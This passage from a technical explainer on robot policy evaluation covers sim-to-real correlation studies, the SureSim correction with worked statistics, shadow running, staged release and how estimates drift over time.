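These figures are imprecise because they cover only five policies. A random ordering would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Each live score in a column also comes from about 45 runs, so its standard error can be as high as 7 points. The tasks differed from SIMPLER's original ones, so newer policies may not be the only reason for SIMPLER's low score.

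Briefly training the policies on simulated demonstrations before the test raised REALM's average rank correlation to 0.875 and halved its MMRV. The policies had learned from real images, and this training probably helped them handle simulated ones. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it reproduced their live weaknesses less accurately than it had without the extra training. The researchers suspect the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks.

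X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares the simulated and live success rates of one policy, trained only on real data, across different tasks. On five general tasks, such as matching blocks to colours, the Pearson correlation was 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precise movements lowered it to 0.74. (For a score that counts partial progress, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.84.) The policy placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of live trials but never in simulation, where the legs of the glasses could fold after a failed attempt and leave the policy unable to recover. These correlations show whether the same tasks are hard in simulation and live, but not whether the better of two policies in simulation would also be better live.

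*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 across six policies in a learned simulator. However, the simulator received each policy's whole sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policies could not react to or exploit errors in the simulated images.

### Policies trained against the simulator

As with RoboWorld, none of these correlations includes a policy trained to score highly in the simulator. Suppose five policies trained on real data succeed in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of live trials, and the simulator overestimates each rate by 10 points. The Pearson correlation is 1 and the MMRV is zero. A developer then trains a sixth policy in the simulator, where it learns an exploit and succeeds in 95% of trials, but it succeeds in only 20% of live trials. Across all six policies, the correlation falls to 0.07 and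 the MMRV rises to 33 points, although the simulator has not changed.

This happened with Singh's learned simulators, where the policies with the highest simulated returns fell in every test episode. A correlation applies to a simulator and a particular set of policies together, so the developer has to run the newly trained policy live to find out whether the correlation still holds after training.

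### Correcting the simulated score

SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses a few live trials to correct the simulated score of one policy. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. The simplest version has four steps:

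1. Draw n situations at random from those the policy will meet.
2. Run the policy in each one live, for a score Y_i, and in a simulated copy, for a score f_i.
3. Run the policy in N further simulated situations of the same kind and take the average score, f̄.
4. Add the average difference between the paired scores:

estimate = f̄ + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The last term estimates the policy's reality gap with the sign reversed, so the method works even if the simulator greatly overrates the policy.

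Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further pairs it succeeds 41 times in simulation and 32 times live, and it never succeeds live where it failed in simulation. The average difference is (32 − 41)/50, or −18 points, so the estimate is 62%. The paired differences have a variance of 0.148, which gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.148/50 + 0.16/1000) ≈ 0.11

The 50 live trials alone would give an estimate of 64%, plus or minus 13 points. Reducing the margin to 11 points without the simulator would take about 74 live trials. Even an unlimited number of further simulated runs would only reduce the margin from 10.9 to 10.6 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 pairs.

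These margins assume roughly normal errors, which is risky with few trials. SureSim's intervals assume only that scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1, and they are valid for any number of trials. Badithela and colleagues compared SureSim with control variates, a related method without this guarantee. In tests where they knew the true average, the control variate intervals could miss it too often as the number of simulated runs grew.

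### When simulated runs help

The correction saves live trials only if the simulator helps to predict which of them will fail. The variance of the paired differences is

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f)

If the paired outcomes are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and subtracting the simulated score only adds noise. The following table compares the example with a case that has the same two success rates but unrelated outcomes.

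| Result of the pair | Example | Unrelated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both | 32 | 26 |
| Succeeds only in simulation | 9 | 15 |
| Succeeds only live | 0 | 6 |
| Fails in both | 9 | 3 |
| Estimate | 62% ± 11 | 62% ± 17 |

If simulated and live outcomes are unrelated, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator and report 64% plus or minus 13 points. When simulated and live scores have equal variance, the correction helps only if their correlation across individual trials of one policy exceeds 0.5. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still not predict which trials of a given policy will fail.

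Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with two policies on a real robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, a general-purpose policy they had fine-tuned on seven objects. To match the pairs more closely, they gave the policy the same random seed in both settings and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. Each estimate used 60 pairs and at least 700 more simulated evaluations.

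| Test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of live scores | Variance of differences | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The π0 tests differ only in whether they include one starting position, which was difficult both live and in the simulator. Without it, π0 averaged 0.98 out of 1 in live trials, but the simulator could not predict the few remaining failures.

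The guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to resemble the live ones. Badithela and colleagues had to take their extra objects from a different collection. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, below π0's live average of 0.825. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of objects, and more simulated runs with objects from that collection would not remove it.

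Developers must also freeze the policy before the live trials. If they correct the scores of 20 candidates and keep the candidate with the highest, its corrected score will still tend to be too high, an effect called the optimiser's curse. Stopping the trials as soon as the result looks good causes a similar bias if developers use ordinary confidence intervals. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated and live results in intervals that stay valid no matter when the developer stops.

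### Shadow running and staged release

Live trials on a test bench can leave out conditions that occur in normal use. In shadow running, a new policy receives the live system's inputs and chooses actions, but the old policy still controls the system. This can reveal, at almost no risk, missing inputs, slow responses and situations the simulator never produced. Shadow running can also fully test a predictor whose forecasts do not affect the outcome, such as a weather forecaster.

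Shadow running does not show what the new policy's actions would have done. If the new policy would send the delivery robot through a door but the old one sends it down the corridor, the log records the disagreement but not that the door is locked. The next input then comes from the corridor, so the new policy is never tested on the results of its own choice. A replay of market history also leaves out the policy's effect on its surroundings, but shadow running does prevent leakage of later information.

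A staged release lets the new policy act in a small share of cases, perhaps 1%, and increases the share if the results are acceptable. This reveals the locked door and limits how many deliveries fail because of it. Rare failures take longer to appear. If the new policy makes 100 deliveries a day and one in 1,000 damages something, the developer needs about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing any damage. Some effects also appear only at a larger scale. For example, 50 robots might block each other in a corridor, so the developer has to keep checking as the share grows.

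The results can mislead if the developer chooses which cases each policy gets. A new policy that gets only daytime deliveries may look better than an old one that also works at night. A randomised comparison, such as the Puffer trial, avoids this but can take many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 62% to 70%, each policy needs about 550 cases. Random assignment also does not prevent one group from affecting the other. If the new policy's robots block the corridor, the old policy's robots get slower too. Assigning each building to a single policy would avoid this.

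### How long an estimate lasts

Live conditions change, so every estimate describes the period when the trials took place. If the developer measures the 18-point correction in March and the building gets heavier doors in June, the estimate will stay at 62% however many simulated runs the developer adds, because both the simulator and the correction describe the old doors. Only new live trials can update it, so it makes sense to save some of the budget for after release and to report the trial dates along with the margin of error.

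A randomised comparison can also help find the cause of a decline. If the developer keeps a small random share of cases on the old policy, a fall in performance in both groups suggests the building or the robots have changed, while a fall only in the new policy's group suggests the change affects something specific to that policy. Hidden drift may not show in either group, because the best action may now be one that neither policy takes.
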